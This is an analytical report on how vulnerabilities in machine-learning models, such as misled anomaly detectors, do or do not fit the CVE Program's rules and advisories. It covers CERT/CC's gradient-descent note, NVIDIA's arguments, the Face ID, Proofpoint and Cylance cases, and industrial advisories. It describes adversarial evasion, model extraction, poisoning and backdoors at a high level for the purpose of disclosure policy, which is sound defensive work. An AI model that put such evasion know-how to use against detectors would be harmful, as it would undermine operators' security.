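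The examples in CERT/CC's note on machine learning classifiers are speech recognition, face recognition and a Tesla that researchers steered out of its lane on a closed course. None of them comes from an industrial plant. The note would cover a detector that sorts plant readings into normal and abnormal if the detector is a neural network trained with gradient descent, but its formal definition would not cover a forecaster that outputs a number. CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution, and it notified no suppliers because the note describes no particular product.

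The note has a VU number but no CVE ID. CERT/CC is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can assign CVE IDs. Spring and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the note, later asked whether CERT/CC could have justified assigning one.

### The test under the 2020 rules

They applied the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v3.0*, which took effect two weeks before the note, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. Version 3.0 did not strictly define a vulnerability and mostly left the decision to the CNA, but it included three tests.

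Spring and colleagues based their case for inclusion on the rules about policy and impact, together with the CNA's discretion. Under rule 7.1.1, everyone had to accept a product owner's judgment that something was a vulnerability, but this did not help because nobody owns gradient descent in the way that a standards body looks after MD5. Under rule 7.1.2, the CNA should count a problem if it found that the problem violated a product's security policy, and here they relied on their argument about error rates. Under rule 7.1.3, the CNA could count a newly reported vulnerability if the report showed a negative impact. They found this test somewhat harder to apply, but thought it likely that some systems that use gradient descent would suffer a negative impact, even if others would not.

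The next step was to decide whether gradient descent, which many products use, should get one ID or thousands. Under rule 7.2.5, the answer depended on whether there was a secure way to use the shared function. Spring and colleagues compared gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for decimals. Floating-point arithmetic has known errors, but programmers know how to handle them, so each program that fails to do so gets its own ID. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the CNA had to assign a single ID covering the algorithm.

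The remaining conditions were easy to meet. The note was public, gradient descent was publicly available, and the case fell within CERT/CC's scope as a coordinator. Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to qualify for a CVE ID.

That conclusion goes slightly further than the rules they applied. The mandatory part covered how many IDs to assign once a CNA had decided that something was a vulnerability. The rules for making that decision were a "should" that depended on an unusual idea of policy and a "may" that depended on impact. CERT/CC could have either assigned an ID or declined to without breaking a rule.

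When Spring and colleagues discussed the result with CERT/CC's analysts, several people in the group thought the note described a weakness and belonged in CWE. They gave three reasons:

- Nobody owns the algorithm, so nobody is responsible for fixing it.
- Not every model takes input that an attacker can control, so the use of gradient descent doesn't show that anyone can exploit the product.
- Many organisations have policies that require them to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, and the only known remedy here was to put general defences around the model.

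The second reason seems the best, because it concerns the definition of a vulnerability. A detector that reads from well-protected sensors may be safe even if it shares its training method with a vulnerable one. The third is a reason to worry about what assigning an ID would set off, and has little to do with whether a vulnerability exists. CWE-1039 also helps the objectors, since it was already two years old and provided a place to record the general problem. Spring and colleagues left the disagreement open and did not know whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

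### The same test in 2026

The CVE Program's rules have changed a good deal since then. This is how the main provisions compare for VU#425163:

| Question | 2020 rules | 2026 rules | Effect on the case for an ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is a vulnerability? | No strict definition | Two-part definition that starts with an instance in a product | Weaker, if both parts must apply |
| Does the supplier's view count? | Others must accept it (7.1.1) | Other CNAs should agree (4.1.1) | None, as there is no supplier |
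| How much harm? | Negative impact may be enough (7.1.3) | CNAs should exclude cases with no security impact (4.1.2) | Small |
| Does bypassing a detector count? | No rule | Normally no (4.1.6) | Weaker for detectors |
| Can old practice become a vulnerability? | No rule | Yes, at the CNA's discretion (4.1.13) | Stronger |
| Can a CNA refuse because it is machine learning? | No specific rule | Not on that basis alone (4.2.3) | Slightly stronger |
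| What if the CNA can't decide? | CNA's discretion | Assign an ID (4.4.3) | Stronger |
| What if there is no secure use? | One ID (7.2.5) | One ID (4.2.14) | Depends on what "secure" means |

The new definition is the main obstacle. An algorithm that appears in thousands of products looks more like a type of error than an instance of one. NVIDIA similarly argues that model failures look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. Its summary of the policy covers a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, but leaves out the half about security policies. If that half is enough on its own, VU#425163 still qualifies, by the same argument about error rates as in 2020.

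Rule 4.1.13 supports giving CVE IDs to algorithms more than it first appears to. The CVE Program's examples include CVE-2004-2761, the ID for MD5, which Spring and colleagues had cited as a precedent for giving an algorithm an ID. Since the rules themselves now include this precedent, a CNA can hardly object that algorithms never get IDs.

The rule about detectors covers only some of the classifiers in the note, since a car's lane-keeping system does not detect attacks. For the classifiers it does cover, CERT/CC's wording supports an exception. CERT/CC wrote that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool or manipulate it. That is close to calling the technique fundamentally ineffective, at least against an adversary, though CERT/CC did not mean that the models are useless.

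Rule 4.2.14 has almost the same wording as its 2020 predecessor, but applying it now might lead to a different answer. Spring and colleagues asked whether anyone knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, whereas the rule is about whether the function can be used securely. A company could use a vulnerable model safely by protecting the inputs or having a person check the outputs, and the advice in CERT/CC's note includes defences of this kind.

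If those defences count as secure use, the CNA must give a separate ID to each known product that lacks them, and the algorithm gets none. The CNA should also assign separate IDs if it is unsure whether secure use is possible. The single ID for gradient descent remains valid only if the CNA is confident that no secure use exists. The same condition applied in 2020, but the answer seemed obvious then because the question was about training.

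A CNA could still defend a CVE ID for VU#425163 under the 2026 rules, but separate IDs for particular products now look easier to justify. They would also be more useful to infrastructure operators. A water company can't do much with a notice that gradient descent is vulnerable, because the notice would apply to much of the machine learning it owns. It could act on a notice that a specific version of a named detector accepts readings from a source that an attacker can reach.

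## Which product is affected and who answers for it

A CNA that accepts a misled detector as a vulnerability must still say which product is affected. Under the CVE Program's rule 5.1.3, a CVE record must identify at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier's name, the product's name and version, and dates. The choice of product also largely determines who handles the report, because under rule 4.2.1 the CNA with the closest scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to handle it.

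### What a record could name

Take a monitoring package at a pumping station, with an anomaly detector that an intruder can mislead by falsifying readings. A CVE record could in principle name any of five things:

| Candidate | At the pumping station | Who could change it | Do CNAs give it IDs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | The method that trained the detector | Nobody in particular | Rarely; MD5 is a precedent |
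| Model file | The detector's trained numbers | Whoever trained it | Disputed |
| Framework | The library that loads and runs the file | The library's maintainers | Routinely |
| Application | The monitoring package | The package's supplier | Routinely |
| Whole plant system | This station's package, sensors and network | The operator | Normally not |

Spring and colleagues use a similar scale for ordinary software, running from the configuration of one installation, through a product's code and the protocols it follows, to algorithms. Most CVE IDs concern a product's code. When a company misconfigures its own server, the resulting vulnerability normally gets no ID, so the whole plant system is a poor candidate for one.

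An ID can also show who has to act. If a communications protocol is insecure no matter how developers implement it, a single ID for the protocol makes it clear that its designers or a standards body must fix it. Spring and colleagues add that a company can patent a specific model for a specific purpose, but not a general algorithm such as logistic regression, so a model file usually has a clearer owner than the algorithm behind it.

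CNAs have trouble naming the affected product even for ordinary software. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), participants thought the affected-products field might be the most critical in a record and the most misunderstood. The workshop also covered two machine-readable naming schemes, one suited to commercial products and the other, the package URL, to open-source packages. A model that people download from a public site could plausibly get a package URL, but a model inside a supplier's monitoring package would probably have no public name of its own.

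### Who decides first

A supplier that is the CNA for its own product may believe that a wrong prediction is never a vulnerability, and so refuse to assign a CVE ID. If the finder reported the problem privately, they must then go through the CVE Program's dispute procedure. If the problem is already public, a Root must make its own decision. This gives finders an awkward incentive to publish first, in a field that already tends to publish without notice.

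The 2026 rules limit the supplier's control in one way. A CNA must let people request an ID without accepting terms that restrict the steps needed to assign and publish it. If it doesn't, it gives up its first chance to assign the ID. A supplier that insists on a restrictive confidentiality agreement before it will discuss its detector could lose its say over the ID.

The supplier may also have obtained the model from another company. Under rule 4.2.16.6, a supplier CNA that learns of a vulnerability in a component it uses must notify the component's supplier and give it the first chance to assign a CVE ID, provided that supplier is a CNA too. This works only if companies that make models join the CVE Program. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), CISA official Cerkovnik calls for them to be more closely involved, possibly as CNAs.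 The program has a pilot for AI labs, but it treats them as researchers who find vulnerabilities, not as suppliers of models.

Under Rule 4.2.13, two monitoring packages that are vulnerable because they share code must share one CVE ID. The CVE Program does not say whether a model's trained weights count as code. Two packages with identical model files would presumably share an ID. If each supplier has retrained the model on its own data, it is hard to tell whether the vulnerable part is still the same. A CNA that is unsure should assign different IDs.

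### The case for naming frameworks and applications

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues in detail against assigning CVE IDs to model files. It says that a model file does nothing until a framework loads it, and that an application decides who may query the model and what happens to its answers. Developers make mistakes in that surrounding software, and they can patch it.

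NVIDIA compares an attack on a model to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries through an application to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on the queries without cleaning them. Similarly, a model that receives a falsified tank reading calculates its output as usual. Any failure was in the application, which did not control access or detect the malicious input.

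NVIDIA proposes two tests for a model CVE. Has the model failed its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, and goes through the main types of attack to show why:

- An attacker who copies a model by querying it repeatedly is exploiting unrestricted access or overly detailed answers.
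- An attacker who recovers training data from a model's answers is exploiting normal behaviour, which the system's developers should limit.
- An attacker who alters inputs to get a wrong answer succeeds because the application does not detect or restrict such inputs.
- Malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file is a fault of the file format or framework, and converting the file to a safe format removes the risk.

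NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberate poisoning during training. Poisoning can leave a hidden behaviour in a specific file, which people can then identify and track, although NVIDIA thinks supply chain checks are often a better answer.

This argument is strongest on who can act. A water company can look up the name and version of its monitoring package, and it knows which supplier to call. It probably doesn't know which model files the package contains, since vendors of proprietary products rarely disclose them. If all models are open to the same attacks, giving each one an ID would also produce thousands of notices repeating the same fact.

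### Testing the premises

Whether the model performs as designed depends on what it was designed to do. A water company buys the package to notice abnormal readings, so the detector fails when falsified readings get through. If the detector's function were only to calculate an output from its inputs, it could never fail NVIDIA's first test. By that standard, a program with a buffer overflow also performs as designed, because it executes exactly the instructions its programmer wrote.

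The comparison with databases is only partly valid, because a developer can separate a user's text from database commands exactly but has no exact way to separate falsified tank levels from real ones. A supplier that could write a reliable check for falsified readings would have little need for the detector. The application can still restrict who supplies the readings, compare them with a second sensor, or reject physically impossible values. So NVIDIA is right that the application should control access, but it also expects the application to recognise malicious inputs, which may be as hard as the model's own task.

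The boundary between a model and the system around it is less clear than NVIDIA suggests. The company lists differential privacy as a system-level protection, but developers usually apply it by adding noise during training, which produces a different model.

The second test, whether the problem is specific to one model, is harder to dismiss. A weakness common to most models belongs in CWE. However, attacks do not always transfer between models, and an operator would want to know whether a particular attack works on the model in the plant.

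NVIDIA's exception for poisoned models only partly fits rule 4.1.8, which covers maliciously modified products. An intruder who swaps a supplier's genuine model for a tampered copy has clearly modified a product. But someone who corrupts the training data does so before there is a finished product to modify, so the CNA would have to rely on the rule's reference to "similar supply chain compromises". A fake maintenance model that someone uploaded as bait was malicious from the start, so it might instead fall under rule 4.1.7, which forbids CNAs to count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. Rule 4.2.18 similarly excludes a backdoor that a university planted in its own model for teaching or research.

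The exception also weakens NVIDIA's general claim. If a file of numbers can be the affected product once someone has poisoned it, then such files are not inherently outside the CVE system. The remaining objection, that an ID for a model would rarely help anyone, is more modest and depends on the case.

### IDs for model files

Spring and colleagues (2020) also considered the opposite policy, in which CNAs give IDs to trained model files. They thought such a file was fairly clearly a product, because it is a component with a defined version and can stay in use for years. Something like this may already have happened with CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID vulnerability that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models.

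Spring and colleagues based their example, an imaginary ID they called "CVE-tee", on a T-shirt pattern designed by researchers that stopped two image-recognition models from detecting the wearer. Versions of both models, already trained on a public set of images, were available to download.

The main benefit of a narrower notice would be specific advice. A notice about gradient descent can recommend only general defences, but a notice about CVE-tee could suggest a dress code where the cameras operate, or infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed one. A notice about a named model for predicting pump failure could tell operators which forecasts to check by inspecting the pump.

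Assigning vulnerability IDs to individual models could require many IDs, because one widely used algorithm can produce a great many models. Spring and colleagues wrote that an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any model then in existence, so every machine-learning system would have an open ID. They saw some benefit in this, because the IDs would warn people to take care. They expected at most several hundred model IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs of all kinds in 2019.

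That estimate now looks low. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on a security database, separate from CVE, that listed 16,977 model identifiers in January 2026. This is about a third of the 48,171 CVEs that Infosecurity Magazine reports for 2025. The database's main categories are malicious code that runs when the model loads, backdoors, and unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model. Evasion is not among them, and including it would add many more entries if most models are vulnerable to it. The database is evidence that people find a list of bad model files useful, even where NVIDIA would blame the file format.

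Copies are another difficulty. One of the T-shirt models first appeared in one programming language, its developers released it in another, and other people later wrote their own versions. Spring and colleagues thought it would be hard to track all the trained model files and everything derived from them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* searched public code for models' exact identifiers, a method that would miss a renamed copy.

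Better records could help users trace which AI systems a new CVE affects. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes an inventory for this purpose, in which developers sign and version the weights (the model's trained numbers), the code and the configuration separately. It also notes that model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, contain no CVE information. Such an inventory would help a utility only if its suppliers filled it in.

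Spring and colleagues also feared that researchers who saw an ID as a mark against their work might stop sharing trained models, especially if nobody could tell them what to change. Utilities and their suppliers share few models anyway, so a drop in sharing would affect infrastructure less, but outsiders can test only the models that are public. They thought the machine learning and security communities could build trust over time, as medical device makers and security teams had begun to do with some help from regulators.

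A change to the CVE rules could make it harder to avoid assigning IDs in large numbers. In September 2026 the CVE Board planned to replace "should" with "must" where the rules call for a separate ID for each vulnerability. If retraining one model doesn't fix the others, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) might no longer be able to use one ID for a family of similar models.

IDs for model files seem most useful when many products contain the same file unchanged. But engineers often fit industrial models to one plant's equipment, and an ID for that plant's file would help nobody else.

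### The AI Working Group's playbook

The CVE Program's working group on AI has moved towards NVIDIA's view. At a workshop in October 2024, according to the CVE Program (2024), the group was still asking what it means for a model to have a vulnerability and whether the programme covers problems that arise while a model works as intended. It had decided that a language model's poor answers do not warrant CVE IDs, but that a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant one. The CVE Program (2026) lists one of the two presenters, Erick Galinkin, as an NVIDIA speaker at a later forum, so the group's agreement with the company may not be entirely independent.

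In January 2025 the group was drafting a document to guide the programme's advice to CNAs. By the end of April it had a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records, according to the CVE Program (2025). In October 2025 the group thought most problems lay in applications, and the draft that reached the CVE Board that month was for organisations releasing products that use AI. It covered issues such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection. Members discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and supported adding case studies to the CVE website.

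No final version of the playbook seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The CVE Program's July 2026 forum was about using AI to find vulnerabilities, and its follow-up actions do not include the playbook. The playbook was not on the Board's 2 September agenda either. Even a finished version might not help much with industrial models, because both issues named in the minutes differ from the problem of falsified readings misleading a detector or forecaster.

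### Vendor, in-house and benchmark cases

The vendor model fits the rules best. By NVIDIA's reasoning, the monitoring package is the right product to name even if the fault lies in the model inside it. The supplier is responsible for both, so it matters less which one a CNA names.

The version number may still mislead if every plant retrains the detector on its own readings. Two stations with version 5 of the package would then have different models, and an attack that works at one may fail at the other. A CVE record can list a product as "unknown" instead of "affected", and that status can be permanent if nobody has investigated. For a retrained detector, the supplier could mark the version it ships as affected and tell customers to test their retrained models. If the supplier offers the detector only as an online service, the CNA must add a tag to the record to show this.

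Rule 4.2.10 advises against IDs for products that were never publicly available, such as an in-house model. This is sensible for a demand forecaster that one electricity company built for itself, because only that company can act on the report, and a public record would mainly tell attackers about a weakness in its systems. The finder still needs a private way to tell the company about the problem.

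If the forecaster runs on a public framework with a coding error, the framework gets the CVE ID, and the electricity company can learn of the error like any other user. If the company adapted its forecaster from a public model that already had the fault, a CNA could name the public model as the affected product. If the company introduced the fault while retraining, rule 4.2.10 would normally apply.

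The benchmark finding may have no affected product. A university group that defeats its own detector could suspect that commercial packages have the same problem, but that suspicion doesn't justify listing them with the "unknown" status. A CNA must first have reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, and success against the group's own model is weak evidence about a package it has never tested. Listing suppliers on that basis would also be unfair to them. The CVE Program tells AI labs in its pilot not to assign an ID if the vulnerable installation "lacks meaningful real-world security relevance", which describes many of these experiments.

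The answer changes if the group attacks a detector that someone else has published for others to use, because whoever maintains that detector can receive a report. The group could also create an affected product by posting its own trained model with the paper, as conferences encourage. It would then be the supplier of a vulnerable model that perhaps nobody uses, and the suppliers of similar detectors in working plants would still have received no report.

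## What existing advisories cover

A few CVE records besides those for Windows Hello and Snort concern misled models. Three of the earliest, from 2019 and 2020, involve a phone, an email filter and an antivirus program. CISA and suppliers have also published advisories for industrial products that use machine learning, but those found so far concern ordinary software faults.

### Face ID, Proofpoint and Cylance

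Disclosure went most smoothly for Apple's face recognition. Face ID on the iPhone X and later models could accept an imitation of the phone's owner, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019). A researcher at a security laboratory of the Chinese company Ant Financial found the problem. Apple assigned the identifier CVE-2019-8760 itself, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019). It released the fix, described as "improving Face ID machine learning models", with iOS 13 on 19 September 2019.

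The Face ID entry is one of about thirty in Apple's bulletin. Like the entries for memory errors, it gives the devices, the impact, a brief description of the fix and a credit. Apple didn't say how much the models had improved or whether they would reject other imitations, but it is just as brief about buffer overflows. iPhone owners only had to install the update.

The flaw also fitted an existing category of vulnerability, because a face recogniser that admits the wrong person fails in much the same way as a faulty password check. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), the Spanish copy of the record, lists it as a medium-severity authentication weakness in all versions before iOS 13.

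Disclosure was less orderly for Proofpoint, which sells a filter that scores incoming email for spam. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, outsiders could learn enough about the filter's model to write emails that it would score favourably. The finders presented their work at DerbyCon, a security conference, in 2019. MITRE, not Proofpoint, later assigned the ID, and it reserved and published the record on 30 March 2020.

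MITRE entered "n/a" in the vendor, product and version fields. Proofpoint Email Protection appears only in the written description, so a program that compares those fields with a company's software list would find no match.

NIST later classified the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison" in NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), part of the US government's annotated copy of the CVE list. This is an odd label for a flaw that let the model's scores reveal too much about how it worked.

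Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes much of the danger. According to the company, the model only detected spam and played no part in blocking viruses, and most customers also ran a newer engine that avoided the problem by adjusting to each recipient. But Proofpoint listed every version of the product as affected, while MITRE's description covers versions only up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint recommended a setting that limits how much of the scores outsiders can see, and offered a second setting as optional. It announced no change to the model. Both sources rate the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

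Cylance's antivirus program uses a neural network to sort files into malicious and harmless. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get most malicious files past the program. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass worked on about 85% of the files tested, and on 50% in Cylance's own tests. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day Skylight Cyber published, and by 21 July had a patch, which it sent to customers automatically.

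BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. CERT/CC published its note, VU#489481, on 1 August, and CISA soon directed users to it in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

Cylance and CERT/CC disagreed about whether the patch had fixed the vulnerability. In the note, Cylance called it "fully remediated". The company had added checks against tampering, adjusted the model and removed the inputs that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC thought these changes should stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but that the remaining inputs "almost certainly" left an attacker enough to work with. It advised customers to keep other layers of detection.

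The CERT/CC note lists no CVE ID and gives no reason. The omission is hard to reconcile with the rest of the note, because CERT/CC called the flaw an instance of a common weakness in machine learning, and the affected product had a name, a supplier and a patch. That is close to the CVE Program's current definition of a vulnerability. A CNA today could cite the rule about bypassing imperfect detectors as a reason not to assign an ID, but that rule was introduced years after the note. Russia's state database does list the flaw, as *The vulnerability of the analysis mechanism of machine learning models* (FSTEC of Russia, 2019), and gives the cause as insufficient checking of input.

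Spring and Householder co-wrote the Cylance note and were also in the group that later asked whether VU#425163 deserved an ID. By then they had seen a case go without an ID even though assigning one would have been much easier.

Proofpoint's filter and Cylance's detector both use a model to screen out unwanted material, and the flaws in both helped attackers get past it. Only the less serious flaw has a CVE ID. It is hard to say why from so few cases, but the outcome seems to have depended as much on which organisation handled the report as on the flaw.

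These databases do not classify either of the two numbered flaws as CWE-1039, although that weakness type already existed. A search for it would miss both, so published lists of CWE-1039 records probably understate how often CNAs have assigned IDs to problems with a model's behaviour.

### Industrial products with machine learning

The clearest industrial example is FactoryTalk Analytics LogixAI, which Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Analytics LogixAI Exposed Redis DB* (2025) describes as "an embedded machine learning solution" that lets control engineers run predictive models inside the company's Logix controllers. Rockwell published the advisory on 9 September 2025, and CISA republished it the same day under the title *Rockwell Automation Analytics LogixAI*.

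A database inside the product had overly loose permissions, so an attacker on the same internal network could read sensitive data and possibly change it. Rockwell Automation found the flaw in routine testing and fixed it in version 3.02. The flaw, CVE-2025-9364, has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. Any product with a badly configured database could have the same flaw, whether or not it contains a machine learning model.

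Neither advisory mentions whether the models use any data from the database, so a reader can't tell whether altered data could affect a prediction. An operator who installs the new version doesn't need to know this, but one who has to wait months for a planned outage might check the predictions more carefully in the meantime if the advisory gave a reason to.

Mitsubishi Electric's MELSOFT MaiLab is harder to classify as a machine learning product. CISA's *Mitsubishi Electric MELSOFT MaiLab* calls it "a data science tool for manufacturing improvement", and neither CISA nor the supplier uses the words "AI" or "machine learning" for it in the advisories. The flaw was an error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library included in MaiLab, and it allowed an attacker to make the product stop working. Mitsubishi Electric's *Denial-of-Service (DoS) Vulnerability due to OpenSSL Vulnerability in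 MELSOFT MaiLab* (2024) lists version 1.06G or later as the remedy.

The MaiLab advisories use the OpenSSL error's ID, CVE-2023-4807, because products that share faulty code share an ID. In May 2025, CISA extended the notice to a second Mitsubishi product in *Mitsubishi Electric MELSOFT MaiLab and MELSOFT VIXIO (Update A)* (2024).

A more recent candidate, Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Analytics PavilionX* (2026), concerns a different kind of product. The software uses model predictive control, an older technique in which a controller works out its next moves from a mathematical description of the process. That description can come from physics or from past data, and Rockwell doesn't call the product machine learning. The flaw was a missing check on who may use one of the product's interfaces, as CISA's *ICSA-26-167-01* confirms.

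| Product | Advisory | How the supplier describes it | Fault | Type | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogixAI | September 2025 | Embedded machine learning | Database open to others on the network | Ordinary software | Rockwell Automation |
| MaiLab | July 2024 | Data science tool | Error in an encryption library | Ordinary software | Mitsubishi Electric |
| PavilionX | June 2026 | Model predictive control | Missing permission check | Ordinary software | Rockwell Automation |

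CISA does not seem to have published any industrial advisory about a model's wrong predictions. This is hard to confirm because its advisories have headings for the supplier, the equipment and the type of vulnerability, but none that shows whether a product contains a model, and many products that do will not have "AI" in the name. Since January 2023, CISA has also stopped updating its advisories on Siemens products after first publishing them, as its *Siemens Industrial Edge Devices* explains, so readers have to follow later changes on Siemens's own site.

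The pattern so far fits NVIDIA's view that vulnerability IDs should be assigned to frameworks and applications rather than models, but it isn't evidence for that view because the record would look the same if nobody had tested the models.

The way suppliers sell these products may be part of the explanation. Rockwell supplies LogixAI, but a plant's own engineers deploy the predictive models that run on it. The product is covered by an advisory process, but the models may be closer to the in-house case.

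### Counts of AI-related CVE records

A wider view comes from Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a study of about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of several AI agents to sort them. One agent proposes a category and another criticises the choice. The categories were:

- **Non-AI**, for records that have nothing to do with AI
- **AI supply chain**, for traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on
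- **Adversarial AI**, for records that involve an attack on the AI itself

The system then matched the adversarial records to the types of attack in a 2025 taxonomy from NIST.

About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Supply chain records, which cover traditional flaws, made up 1.05% of the total. Adversarial records, which cover attacks on AI, were about half as common, at 0.52%, or about 670 in five years. Their number increased from 2024, but Maugeri found that some of NIST's attack types were still poorly represented.

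The LogixAI flaw would belong in the supply chain category under this scheme. The MaiLab flaw would probably count as non-AI, because the record for CVE-2023-4807 describes an OpenSSL error with no obvious link to data science tools. A study that starts from CVE records can therefore miss AI products that a flaw affects. Even if such a study went back to 2019, it would miss the Cylance flaw, which never received a CVE ID.

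These figures are also sensitive to classification errors. The adversarial category is so small that if the system had wrongly placed just one in 200 of the non-AI records in it, those errors would account for about 630 of its 670 entries. The real error rate may be much lower, but the 0.52% is more reliable as a sign that such records are rare than as a measurement. Maugeri recommends using more capable language models and adding the full text of advisories and their weakness types, which suggests that short CVE descriptions often leave out information a classifier needs.

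Counts of AI vulnerabilities depend heavily on the definition used. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security company TrendAI, found that 6,086 of 330,239 CVE records from 2018 to 2025 "directly affect AI systems". The 2,130 from 2025 alone exceed Maugeri's total for 2021 to 2025. TrendAI's definition includes flaws in hardware such as graphics chips, which few people would call flaws in a model. Neither total is much help to an operator who wants to know whether anyone has reported a problem with anomaly detectors.

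Earlier separate lists stayed small. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts entries from contributors and gives each an ID. Its public list had 13 vulnerabilities for 2022, 27 for 2023, and none for later years, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). AVID currently covers only problems that arise during model development, so a detector misled in a working plant would not have fitted there either.

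### Why the record may be empty

If an operator finds no advisory about its anomaly detector, the least likely explanation is that the detector is sound. Academic groups have misled many detectors of the same general kind, and in 2019 CERT/CC expected other security products based on machine learning to have weaknesses like Cylance's. More plausibly, the flaws exist but do little harm, because an engineer or a conventional alarm would catch the error. Proofpoint made a similar argument about its filter. If that argument holds for most plants, few flaws may deserve an advisory, but nobody seems to have gathered evidence on whether it does.

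Another explanation is that nobody reports such flaws. Outsiders found the problems in Face ID, Proofpoint's filter and Cylance's detector, all products that a researcher can buy or at least interact with from outside. The suppliers themselves reported all the industrial flaws in the table. Industrial software is expensive and often runs only with the right equipment, so independent researchers have much less chance to test it. Rockwell's routine testing found a badly configured database and a missing permission check, the kinds of flaws that ordinary security testing looks for. The advisories give no sign of whether the company also tries to make its customers' models produce wrong outputs.

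Some participants in the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues summarised thought AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary ones, which gives companies a strong incentive not to disclose them. Without settled norms, a company might prefer not to learn about its own flaws and spend too little on finding them. Musser and colleagues add that this problem is not unique to AI, and that norms for other kinds of vulnerability emerged gradually. AI bug bounties at the time mostly rewarded people for finding bias, so they did little to encourage security reports.

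Finders may also have nowhere to send a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Established industrial suppliers such as Rockwell and Siemens do have reporting channels, but their staff may have no category for a report about a wrong prediction. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) similarly argues that ordinary cybersecurity reporting is not enough for AI security.

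The lack of a place to publish can't be the whole explanation, however. Apple, MITRE and CERT/CC each published a flaw in a model's behaviour, under three different arrangements, well before anyone had written rules about AI. AVID, which was designed for this purpose, received 40 entries in two years. A new channel would probably receive few reports unless researchers had products to test and some reason to report what they found.

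Some flaws may also disappear before anyone writes about them. Cylance described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining, and Proofpoint was updating its spam rules every five minutes. A supplier that changes its product this often could remove a flaw during routine updates, without treating it as a vulnerability or telling customers. Heavier workloads could also delay the disclosure of other flaws. Participants at a July 2026 forum reported that their vulnerability workloads had risen sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

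In-house models and benchmark findings normally get no CVE IDs, so flaws of both kinds could be common and serious without appearing in the advisories. An operator can learn something from the absence of an advisory only for the vendor model, and even then can't tell whether the detector has passed every test or has never been tested.

It would help to know how many times suppliers and CNAs have turned away a report about a model. If the number were large, the definitions and scope rules would be the main obstacle, and if it were close to zero, the problem would be access and incentives. Maugeri and TrendAI could not have measured this, because both started from records that a CNA had already agreed to publish.

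## Fixing a model and rating the danger

Rockwell Automation's advisory on LogixAI gave operators a version to install and a severity score. An advisory about a detector that an intruder can mislead would need both, but they are harder to provide. The supplier may have no version that fixes the flaw, and the usual scoring method can give it almost any score.

### Fixes and mitigations

A fix removes a vulnerability, while a mitigation only reduces the danger. Spring and colleagues count two things as fixes: installing a patch that removes the vulnerable code, and retiring the vulnerable system. If a pump controller accepts commands from anyone on its network, an update that makes it verify the sender is a fix. A firewall that keeps outsiders off the network is a mitigation, because the controller would still accept their commands if they got through. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation*,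 part of its guide to disclosure, treats mitigation advice as a temporary measure at best.

Suppliers can fix some problems with models. If a monitoring package ignores one tank sensor because of a coding error, the supplier can correct the code. If someone has poisoned a model, the supplier can go back to a clean copy, or retrain the model after identifying the bad data.

Evasion is harder to fix, because no line of code is wrong. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, say that dealing with a model's problems may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Redefining the purpose doesn't change the model. A supplier could state that its detector is meant to catch failing equipment and not deliberate tampering. That would be useful to a water company that had assumed otherwise, but an intruder could get past the detector as easily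 as before.

### What retraining can promise

CERT/CC recommends adversarial training in VU#425163, its note on gradient descent. In this method, developers add deliberately altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. CERT/CC calls this the only well-tested defence for a model that must handle hostile input. It makes attacks significantly harder but doesn't guarantee that the model is safe. CERT/CC says that cleaning inputs before they reach the model does not work when the adversary knows about the cleaning.

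Cattell and colleagues are less concerned about altered inputs, which they say people often treat as a low priority because something as simple as compressing an image can defeat them. The two positions are compatible if compression defeats only attacks whose designers did not expect it. It seems safer for a plant to assume that the attacker does expect it.

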